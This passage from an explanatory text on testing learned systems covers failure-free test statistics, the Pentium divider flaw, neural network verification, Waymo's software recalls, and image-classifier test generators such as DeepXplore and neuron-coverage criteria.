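Knowledge of the design can also greatly reduce the number of tests needed. A tester who knows that only 0.5% of divisors are at risk can draw numbers from those alone, which raises the failure rate about 200 times and cuts the number of tests from 27 billion to about 130 million. When Nicely tested his replacement chips this way, he ran billions of divisions with the critical bit patterns and found no errors, which is much stronger evidence than the same number of random divisions would have been. Researchers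 who search image classifiers for failing inputs hope for a similar reduction, but they have no proof of which inputs are at risk.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers often require that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. For cars, the calculation is the same with miles in place of hours. For this reason, Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates for safety-critical software.

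A Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a tester who knows nothing about *p* treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* tests without a failure, the probability that the next *m* tests will also pass is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). If *m* equals *n*, this is about one half, so a system that has run perfectly for a year has only about an even chance of running perfectly for another. To be more confident, the tester needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works or how similar systems have performed.

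Every change to the system also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because it may change which inputs cause the system to fail. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free tests restarts from zero. An engineer can sometimes argue that a small correction to a program leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged, but this is much harder to argue for a retrained model.

### What the size of the input space explains

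Learned models usually have far more possible inputs than a divider. Nicely puts the number of possible operand pairs for the Pentium at 2.28 × 10⁴⁷. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible 28 by 28 digit images of the kind described earlier. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, which gives about 10⁴⁷³⁴⁷⁹ possible images.

A large number of possible states can make formal methods hard to scale, but it doesn't by itself make reliability hard to estimate accurately. Many writers still treat numbers like these as the main obstacle to testing. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023), for example, attributes both problems to the explosion in the number of possible states.

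If a tester estimates the failure rate *p* from *n* inputs drawn at random from the operational profile, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs, and neither does the formula for failure-free tests. Suppose the bank tests its digit reader on 10,000 randomly chosen images and finds 50 errors. The estimated error rate is 0.5%, give or take about 0.14 percentage points, and that margin would be the same if the images were a thousand times larger. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a country as for a city.

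If the bank put each small grey image in the middle of a large colour image that is otherwise black, the number of possible inputs would rise from 10¹⁸⁸⁸ to 10⁴⁷³⁴⁷⁹. The bank would need no additional tests, because the extra images would never occur.

The number of possible inputs determines whether every one can be tested. At two million divisions a second, a single Pentium could test all 70 trillion pairs of single-precision operands in about 13 months, and 400 Pentiums could do it in a day. Testing every double-precision pair on one Pentium would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. A learned model is therefore no harder to test exhaustively, in practice, than an ordinary double-precision divider.

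### The obstacles that remain

Ruling out a failure rate of *p* takes 3/*p* tests, whatever the size of the input space, so a low rate requires many tests. That number is often manageable for a processor, but for a learned model, someone also has to collect an input from real use for each test.

A more serious problem is that both formulas assume the test inputs come from the same profile as the inputs in use. In the table of Pentium failure rates, moving from random numbers to whole numbers reduced by a millionth makes double-precision failures more than 20 million times as frequent. Ellis and colleagues make the same criticism of accuracy on a test set, which assumes that most future data will be like past data. A tester can allow for some change in the profile, because if no input becomes more than *k* times as likely as it was during testing, the failure rate rises by at most a factor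 of *k*. But this is useful only if someone can put a limit on *k*, and there is no such limit for inputs that never occurred in the tests.

A test also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the output is correct. A tester can easily check a division by multiplying the quotient by the divisor or repeating the division on another chip, but checking a reading of handwriting requires a person to look at the image. If a clerk needs five seconds for each image, checking 3 million images takes more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Checking 27 billion would take nearly 19,000 years. Clerks also make mistakes. The bank can re-examine the images on which the clerk and the model disagree, but it won't find those they misread in the same way.

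Finally, a learned model usually lacks a specification that lets a tester treat many inputs as one case. Division has such a specification. The sign and the power of two do not affect whether a division fails, so one test covers every pair of numbers that differs only in these. Nobody has such a rule for images. Two images of a seven that look alike to a clerk may get different outputs from the model, so a test of one is only weak evidence about the other. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues argue in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) that a specification for a learned system has to cover the training data and the learning process as well as the code.

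### Verifying a divider and verifying a network

With an exact specification, a verifier can prove that a divider is correct without testing individual numbers. The proof uses the rule that the remainder must stay within 8/3 of the divisor. For each table entry, the verifier checks that the entry's digit keeps the next remainder within this limit for all the remainders and divisors that lead to that entry. If every reachable entry passes, the remainder stays within the limit at every step of every division. About 2,000 checks therefore cover more than 10⁴⁷ pairs of operands.

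Edelman describes a method by Bryant that checks such a table automatically and would have exposed the five wrong entries. He cautions that it isn't clear whether the method could be applied directly to the chip, and that it requires knowing which entries the circuit can never reach. Without that knowledge, it may reject a correct table. Intel's repair made the upper part of the table less dependent on this knowledge. According to *Intel's $475 million error*, the engineers filled all the unused entries with 2, so it no longer mattered whether they had been right about which ones the circuit could reach. The new circuit was also about a third smaller.

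A proof is only as reliable as the person or program that checks it. Pratt warns that hand-checked proofs create false confidence, because engineers who believe a design has been proved correct see less reason to have a computer check it.

The first difficulty in verifying a neural network is stating what to prove. No formula defines a 7, so nobody can write the property "the model reads every 7 correctly" in a form that a computer can check. Researchers usually prove a narrower property, such as that the model still reads one particular image as a 7 when every pixel changes by up to five grey levels. The verification program calculates the range of values each pixel can take, then the range each unit in the first layer can produce, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score for 7 is above the highest possible score for every other digit, the property holds.

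This one proof covers about 10⁸¹⁶ images. The size of the network is a greater difficulty than the number of images. The ranges the verifier calculates are wider than the true ones, and they widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything. The verifier can narrow them by splitting the problem into cases. In a common type of network, each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. If the verifier can't rule out either behavior for 50 units, it may have to consider 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion.

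Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020 and concluded that no method yet existed for certifying machine learning systems, that is, for a third party to give written assurance that a system meets its requirements. Verification tools have since become faster and can handle larger networks, but as of 2025 most published proofs still concerned small changes to chosen inputs, on networks far smaller than the largest in use. A proof of this kind for one clear 7 would not have helped the bank with the £710 cheque, because shortening the top stroke turns some pixels from black to white, a change of far more than five grey levels.

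## Waymo's software recalls: rare road situations found only in service

Because nobody can yet prove that a large learned system is correct, companies test self-driving cars as far as they can and fix the remaining faults as they appear on the road. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody behind the wheel, so no operator can step in as Uber's was meant to in Tempe. When Waymo finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo owns all its cars, so no customer has to take one to a garage for a recall, and the company has often installed the new software before filing the report.

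### The towed pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, neither Waymo car was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt.

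A towed vehicle normally follows the vehicle pulling it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), this pickup never lined up behind the tow truck because the wheels on its rearmost axle were at a sharp steering angle, and the software may have predicted its motion wrongly. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) is more definite and attributes the wrong prediction to the lasting mismatch between the directions of the two vehicles. Waymo left the "cause" field of the NHTSA form empty, so outsiders can't tell how the software made its prediction. But the software must have detected the pickup to predict its motion, so the car hit something its sensors had already picked up, as in Tempe.

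Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 cars by 12 January 2024. None of the later recalls described below involves a towed vehicle.

### Why one pattern can defeat a whole fleet

On the NHTSA form, the manufacturer gives the percentage of recalled vehicles that have the defect. For a bad batch of brake hoses from a supplier, this may be a few per cent. Waymo answered 100%, because every car ran the same software and so had the same failure region.

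Human drivers differ from one another, so if one in a thousand would have hit the pickup, the chance of two unrelated drivers hitting it in a row would be one in a million. But once one car has hit it, a second car with identical software will probably hit it too if it approaches in the same lane. The first collision does not affect how the second car drives until an engineer changes the software.

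The Phoenix collisions could still have been bad luck, but events on two days in 2026 are stronger evidence of a software fault. On 19 April Waymo recorded five cases in Phoenix of its cars driving past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cars running the same software may not all fail at the same scene, because each arrives at a different speed and in different traffic. Waymo has not published how many of its cars passed the same cones and stayed out, so the probability of failure cannot be calculated.

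### Poles, gates and chains

The table lists Waymo's later recalls.

| Recall | Situation | Vehicles | Repair | Recurrence after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Pole within the road | 672 | New software and map by 6 June 2024 | No later recall |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | New software by 26 December 2024 | No later recall |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software by 17 November 2025 | Yes |
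| May 2026 | Flooded high-speed roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive | No later recall |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software by 29 June 2026 | Yes |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving for now | Software repair still to come |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | New software by 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

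On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
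- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Tests can easily miss a combination like this. If each condition held independently on one occasion in 50, all four would hold together on one in 6.25 million. The low damage score was the misprediction, and a hard edge on the map would have guarded against it. Waymo improved the software's response to poles and added the missing edges to the map, finishing both repairs 16 days after the collision.

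The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The question is fair because a tester doesn't need all four conditions to find a wrong score. Running the perception software on recordings of a few thousand poles and checking the scores might have been enough to find it.

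Waymo took much longer to fix collisions with gates and chains. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation and asked Waymo about seven collisions with such barriers, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists nine more, the last on 11 December 2024, while the company was still rolling out the repair. Waymo wrote that it had already identified the problem and was working on it when the investigation began. It attributed the collisions either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded, so this recall may cover several faults. Waymo claimed only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

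### School buses: an update that woke a dormant fault

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

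Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software had long included a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and before this release the feature had caused no trouble at stopped school buses. Afterward, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

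The fault was therefore in the order of priority between two rules, and it had no effect until another part of the software changed. Waymo did not report whether the new predictions were better or worse on average. Even better predictions could have triggered the fault, so a test of the prediction component alone might have shown only an improvement.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says the Austin district reported five more incidents after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service near its schools.

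The violations continued into 2026. The NTSB, which is investigating, says that on 12 January a car passed a stopped school bus in Austin after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to a question from the car. The agent failed as a safeguard, as the operator did in Tempe, although the agent only had to answer a question. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

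In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had been adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Those incidents show that the failure remained, but not that the repair made things worse or had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and nearly a year passed between that point and the new inquiry, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped a lot. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and report it, and the first known case did not lead to one.

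### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but did not stop. The detection was correct, so the fault was in how the rest of the software responded to it.

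The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This makes inputs in the failure region *F* less likely to occur but does not change the region itself. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reported in May that service in San Antonio was still suspended and that Waymo was working on additional software safeguards.

Several attempts to fix how Waymo's software handles freeway construction zones have failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. After the April events in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures. The seven cars in the Bay Area drove into closed lanes the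 following month. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, installed new software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a fix.

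The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction. Waymo's software seems to have dropped the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view, much as Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's tracking history when it reclassified her.

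### What the mileage can prove

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Given the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death, by the same formula as for failure-free divisions. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

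According to NHTSA (2025), Waymo's driverless fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about 2 million a week. At that rate it would have reached about 240 million miles by mid-November 2026, and the actual total is probably higher because the fleet has grown.

But, as with the Pentium tests, the mileage count, strictly speaking, restarts with every change to the software. The release with the school bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began replacing it. Cars drove roughly 14 million miles with it in that time, or 5% of the distance required. Miles from earlier releases can't count fully toward the rest, because no amount of driving before August 2025 would have revealed the fault.

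Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo has since claimed reductions of 91%, in figures NPR reported in December 2025, and 95%, in figures Rivers cites. NPR also mentions two independent analyses, by a technology news site and a newsletter, that support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

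### A good average with one near-certain failure

These results are compatible with a car that fails nearly every time it meets a particular pattern. Let *A* be the set of inputs that contain the pattern. The overall probability of failure is

*P*(*F*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*F* | *A*) + *P*(not *A*) × *P*(*F* | not *A*)

where *P*(*F* | *A*) is the probability of failure when the pattern is present. Even if that probability is 1, the first term can't be larger than *P*(*A*), which is tiny for a rare pattern.

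In an invented example, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi has 0.8, or 80% fewer. Engineers then install an update that makes the robotaxi crash every time it meets a certain kind of roadworks, which happens once in 10 million miles. The robotaxi's rate rises to 0.9, still 77.5% below the human rate. No one would spot the change in the average, but a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would have one of these crashes every five weeks.

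The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A road worker spends all day around roadworks that a passenger may never go near. Crash statistics also leave out failures that don't end in a crash. None of the school bus violations in Waymo's recall report involved a collision, so they didn't affect the comparison with human drivers.

The same cars may do very well in a more familiar emergency. In January 2026, one of them hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's claims that the car braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. Federal agencies are still investigating. A car could brake faster than a person for a child and still drive between traffic cones whose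 meaning a learner driver would understand.

### Do the recalls show that the system works?

Waymo presents its recalls as evidence that it takes safety seriously, and the case of the towed pickup supports this. Few test engineers would have thought of a truck travelling backwards at an angle in the wrong lane. Two minor collisions revealed the fault, and a month later no car in the fleet had it. Because the cars share software, two of them failed on the same pattern, but one repair could also reach the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a collision improves only his or her own driving.

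A pattern that occurs on average once in 10 million miles has about a 63% chance of appearing in the first 10 million miles and is almost certain to appear in the first 100 million. A fleet that drives further will therefore encounter more of its software's faults, even if the software is getting better, so the growing number of recalls is not good evidence against Waymo.

The case against Waymo is that most of the other situations were foreseeable. Learner drivers read about school buses, closed lanes and police hand signals before they take a test. Waymo can reply that only the general situation was foreseeable, while the failure depended on details such as the missing edge on the map beside the pole. That defence is reasonable for the pole but weaker for school buses, because the cars' behaviour got worse with a particular release. Engineers normally repeat old tests after changing software,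 and a large set of simulated encounters with stopped buses would have had a good chance of revealing the change. The defence is weakest for the closed lanes, where the cars failed again after Waymo had installed a repair.

Fixing faults after release also depends on the first failures being harmless. The Austin and Atlanta school districts recorded 25 violations in 2025, none of which led to a collision. If each pass carried the same independent risk, 25 without a collision would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 11% per pass. Waymo argues that the real risk was much lower because the sensors that detect pedestrians were working normally as the cars passed the buses. That is probably right, but it means that once a car had wrongly driven on, a child's safety depended on the same software detecting the child and braking in time.

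## Image classifiers: searching for failing inputs with test generators

Waymo discovered most of its cars' faults when the cars met unusual situations on the road. Researchers who test image classifiers, models that assign each picture to a class such as "7" or "castle", try to find failing inputs before release. They write programs called test generators, which alter or create images until the classifier gets one wrong. A generator can produce thousands of failing images in an hour, whereas a random sample of images contains few if the classifier is good. Unlike a random sample, though, a generator doesn't show how often such failures would occur in use.

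### Deciding whether an output is wrong

A test generator needs an oracle to supply the correct label for every image it makes, and asking a person to label each one costs too much. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this problem is inherent in the technology, because people train a classifier when they have no other program that gives the right answer, and so have none to check it against.

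One way round the problem is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Suppose the bank turns an image of a handwritten digit by five degrees. It is still the same digit, so the model should give the same output for both images:

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the image, *T* is the small rotation and *f* gives the model's output. If the model classifies the original as a 7 and the rotated copy as a 1, the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing the correct digit. In some relations, the output should change, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

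A relation can't reveal an error that the model makes on both images. The model that read the 7 on the £710 cheque as a 1 would probably still output a 1 after a small rotation, so the relation would hold. Nobody can write a simple relation for the length of the top stroke either, because shortening it far enough turns a 7 into a 1.

According to Dunn and colleagues, most generators start from an image that someone has already labelled and allow only changes that should leave the label correct, such as tiny changes to the pixels, artificial fog or a different brightness. These generators can therefore expose only the faults that those changes trigger.

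### DeepXplore: making several networks disagree

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used a different oracle. It compared the outputs of several neural networks trained separately for the same task. If two digit readers output 7 and a third outputs 1, at least one of them is wrong. Software testers call this differential testing and had long used it on ordinary programs. *RobOT* (2021), which presents a later testing method, describes DeepXplore as the first work on testing deep neural networks.

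DeepXplore starts from a seed, an ordinary image that all the networks classify alike, and changes it until they disagree. It chooses the changes using gradients, which measure how much a number computed by a network would rise or fall if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

For a seed that shows a 7, the search runs as follows:

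1. Pick one network at random to be the odd one out.
2. Pick a neuron, a single computing unit in a network, that no test image has activated so far.
3. Compute the gradient of a score that rises when the other networks become more confident that the image is a 7, when the odd one out becomes less confident, and when the chosen neuron's output increases.
4. Adjust the gradient to keep the image realistic, for example by changing every pixel by the same amount, so that the picture only gets lighter or darker.
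5. Move the image one step in that direction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the odd one out gives a different answer from the others. Then save the image, record which neurons it activated and go on to the next seed.

The score in step 3 is

score(*x*) = sum of *F*ₖ(*x*) over the other networks − λ₁*F*ⱼ(*x*) + λ₂*f*ₙ(*x*)

where *F*ₖ(*x*) is the confidence of network *k* that the image is a 7, *j* is the odd one out, and *f*ₙ(*x*) is the output of the chosen neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. With three networks that are each 96% confident and λ₁ = 1, the confidence terms add up to 0.96 + 0.96 − 0.96 = 0.96. If the search brings the odd one out down to 0.2 while the others stay at 0.9, they add up to 1.6.

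Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: reading digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. Using 2,000 seeds, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network, and a laptop found one in less than a second on average. One steering network turned left when shown a picture of a bend, but turned right, towards the guard rail, when the picture was slightly darker.

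The failing images can also help trace a fault in the training data. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the 9s in a set of training images as 1s and trained a network on the result. They then generated images that this network classified as 1 and a sound network classified as 9. By finding the training images most similar to these, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled ones.

The method works only if the networks differ. When Pei and colleagues compared two small digit readers whose training data differed by a single image, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. The method also misses any error that all the networks share. If the bank trained three digit readers on the same collection, with too few short-topped 7s, all three might read £710 as £110. The method also finds mispredictions rather than failures of a whole system.

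### Neuron coverage

Step 2 is meant to keep the search from repeatedly finding the same kind of failure. To guard against a similar problem, testers of ordinary software measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. This measure is useless for a neural network. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran 100% of the code in each of 15 networks.

They proposed neuron coverage instead. This is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates, meaning that it pushes their output above a threshold *t*:

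NC(*T*) = (number of neurons *n* with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*) / (total number of neurons)

Here *T* is the set of test images. With outputs scaled to between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network. A full set of 10,000 digit images covered between 57.7% and 83.6%. Testers can therefore use neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, to distinguish a small test set from a large one.

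The argument for neuron coverage is that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature of the image, so an inactive neuron may represent an untested rule. In one digit classifier, two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 activated neurons, out of about 84 each, while two images of different digits shared only 46. This shows that coverage reflects the variety of digits in a test set. But a tester can get that variety from ten neatly written digits, without including any that are hard to read.

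The result also depends heavily on the threshold. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage, presumably with a lower threshold or different networks, and reports failures that remained after coverage was complete. If 25 images are enough, testers can't use the measure to decide when to stop.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

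Other researchers responded with finer measures. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes DeepGauge, a set of criteria by Ma and colleagues. One criterion divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside the expected range. DeepHunter, a later generator, used these criteria to guide its search.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questioned whether such tools found failures because they raised coverage. Its preliminary experiments suggested that failing images exist almost everywhere in the space that coverage criteria divide up. If so, a search designed to fool the network will find them whether or not it also tries to raise coverage.

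DeepXplore's own results are consistent with this. In three runs with 2,000 digit images each, rewarding coverage reduced disagreements from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. Pei and colleagues argue that the images found with this reward were more diverse, because they were 7% to 30% further from their seeds. However, the search in this experiment could only make images lighter or darker, so a greater distance meant a bigger change in brightness, which is weak evidence of a different fault.

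In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified existing attack algorithms, which look for small changes that fool a classifier, to also reward higher neuron coverage. As coverage rose, the tests found fewer defects, the images looked less natural, and the classifier's outputs favoured some classes more strongly. They concluded that coverage may not be a meaningful goal for a generator.

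Yan and colleagues reached a similar result by retraining models on images from DeepHunter. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that model quality did not rise with coverage and that DeepHunter was less effective than a standard attack that uses only gradients.

A defender of coverage could reply that a search with two goals usually does worse at each, so finding fewer defects when coverage is a goal doesn't prove that coverage is useless for judging an existing test set. This is a fair point, but a defender who makes it gives up coverage as a search goal, which is how DeepXplore used it, and still has to show that test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

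Another reply is that the idea was sound but the measure was crude. Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which drops the threshold and measures how widely the outputs of each layer's neurons vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this value can fall when a tester adds tests. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of 5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests.

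Yuan and colleagues partly foresaw this problem and chose to ignore any test that would lower the value. But the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the tester keeps all four tests and ends at 62.5. If they come last, the tester ignores them and ends at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it gives no signal to stop testing.

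Some newer criteria are based on the images instead of the neurons. Input Domain Coverage compresses each image into a small number of features and counts which combinations of features appear in the tests. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. De Vita and colleagues cite a similar result from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found that more varied sets of images exposed more groups of mispredictions. This evidence suggests that varying the images is more useful to a tester than looking for inactive neurons.

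### Planting faults to measure a generator

The number of failing images is a poor measure of a generator, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find. Dunn and colleagues avoided this problem by planting known faults. They retrained image classifiers on several hundred pictures chosen so that an irrelevant feature predicted the class. For example, they labelled buildings under a clear sky "palace" and buildings under a cloudy sky "castle". They then checked on separate pictures that the classifier had learned the bias. Similar faults arise by accident when an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with the class in the training data.

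The generator uses a second network trained to produce realistic pictures of a requested class. The early layers control large features, such as the position and shape of objects. The generator first produces a picture of a palace, then adjusts the values in the first 6 of the network's 18 layers until the classifier outputs "castle". A limit on the total adjustment is meant to keep the building a palace. Each test took 48 seconds on average.

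Dunn and colleagues generated 200 tests for each of eight faults, half in each direction. They compared the picture before and after each adjustment and recorded whether the planted feature had changed as expected for that fault, for instance whether the sky had clouded over.

| Classes | Planted feature | Tests showing the fault, first class to second | Tests showing the fault, second class to first |
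|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, husky | Snow, grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, castle | Clear sky, cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, monitor | Switched on, switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, ballpoint pen | Slopes down, slopes up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, cup | Handle on the right, on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp, volcano | Strong colours, weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, golden retriever | Tongue in, tongue out | 25% | 34% |
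| Orange, lemon | Leaves, no leaves | 69% | 11% |

The average is 44%. Dunn and colleagues put the figure for earlier methods at zero, because tiny pixel changes can't make a clear sky cloudy. They suggest that the low values may occur because the classifier learned a different shortcut from the one they intended, or because the image generator is bad at drawing the change, since it rarely produces lemons surrounded by leaves.

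These percentages probably overstate what a tester would notice. Dunn and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, which they acknowledge is partly subjective, and they knew which feature to look for. A tester who didn't know might easily overlook a change of slope in 9 pictures out of 100. The table also has no figures for classifiers without a planted fault. If castles do appear under cloudier skies in ordinary photographs, some skies would cloud over even without a fault.

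Dunn and colleagues also ran the generator on a very accurate, unaltered classifier, using the same pairs of classes. The generator produced at least 200 failing images for every pair, but the failures did not follow any simple rule such as "clouds mean castle". The planted faults are therefore easier to explain than natural ones, and someone testing a real classifier may find hundreds of failures without knowing what they have in common.

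The generator also seems to find different faults from those that pixel changes reveal. Dunn and colleagues took images that the high-accuracy classifier had misclassified and gave them to two other classifiers trained to resist pixel changes. These two got 56% and 53% of the pixel-change images right, but only 27% and 24% of the new generator's images. The gap was smaller with images made for an older classifier, where they got 36% and 32% of the pixel-change images right and 25% and 22% of the generator's.

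### When the generated image is no longer valid

Larger changes to an image expose more faults but are also more likely to change the correct answer. In earlier experiments by the same group, people judged that about 80% of the generated tests still showed the original class. Dunn and colleagues consider this high enough to reveal faults, and add that more computing time can raise it. But it is too low for measuring how often a classifier fails. If the change has turned a palace into a castle, "castle" is the correct output, but the test counts it as a failure.

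This problem gets worse as classifiers improve. Suppose a generator alters 1,000 images of a 7, and 50 of them become genuine 1s. A poor classifier misreads 200 of the other 950 and correctly outputs 1 for the 50, so the tester sees 250 apparent failures, of which 20% are false. A good classifier misreads only 10 of the 950, so the tester sees 60 apparent failures, of which 83% are false.

Dunn and colleagues argue that an image doesn't have to look realistic as long as people can recognise it. If adding clouds to an artificial-looking palace makes the classifier output "castle", the classifier is using the wrong feature. That is a good argument when the aim is to diagnose a fault. But the bank also wants to know how many wrong payments to expect, and for that it needs images of handwriting that customers would actually produce, because a recognisable image may never occur in practice.

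### Why rare failures can lie close to ordinary images

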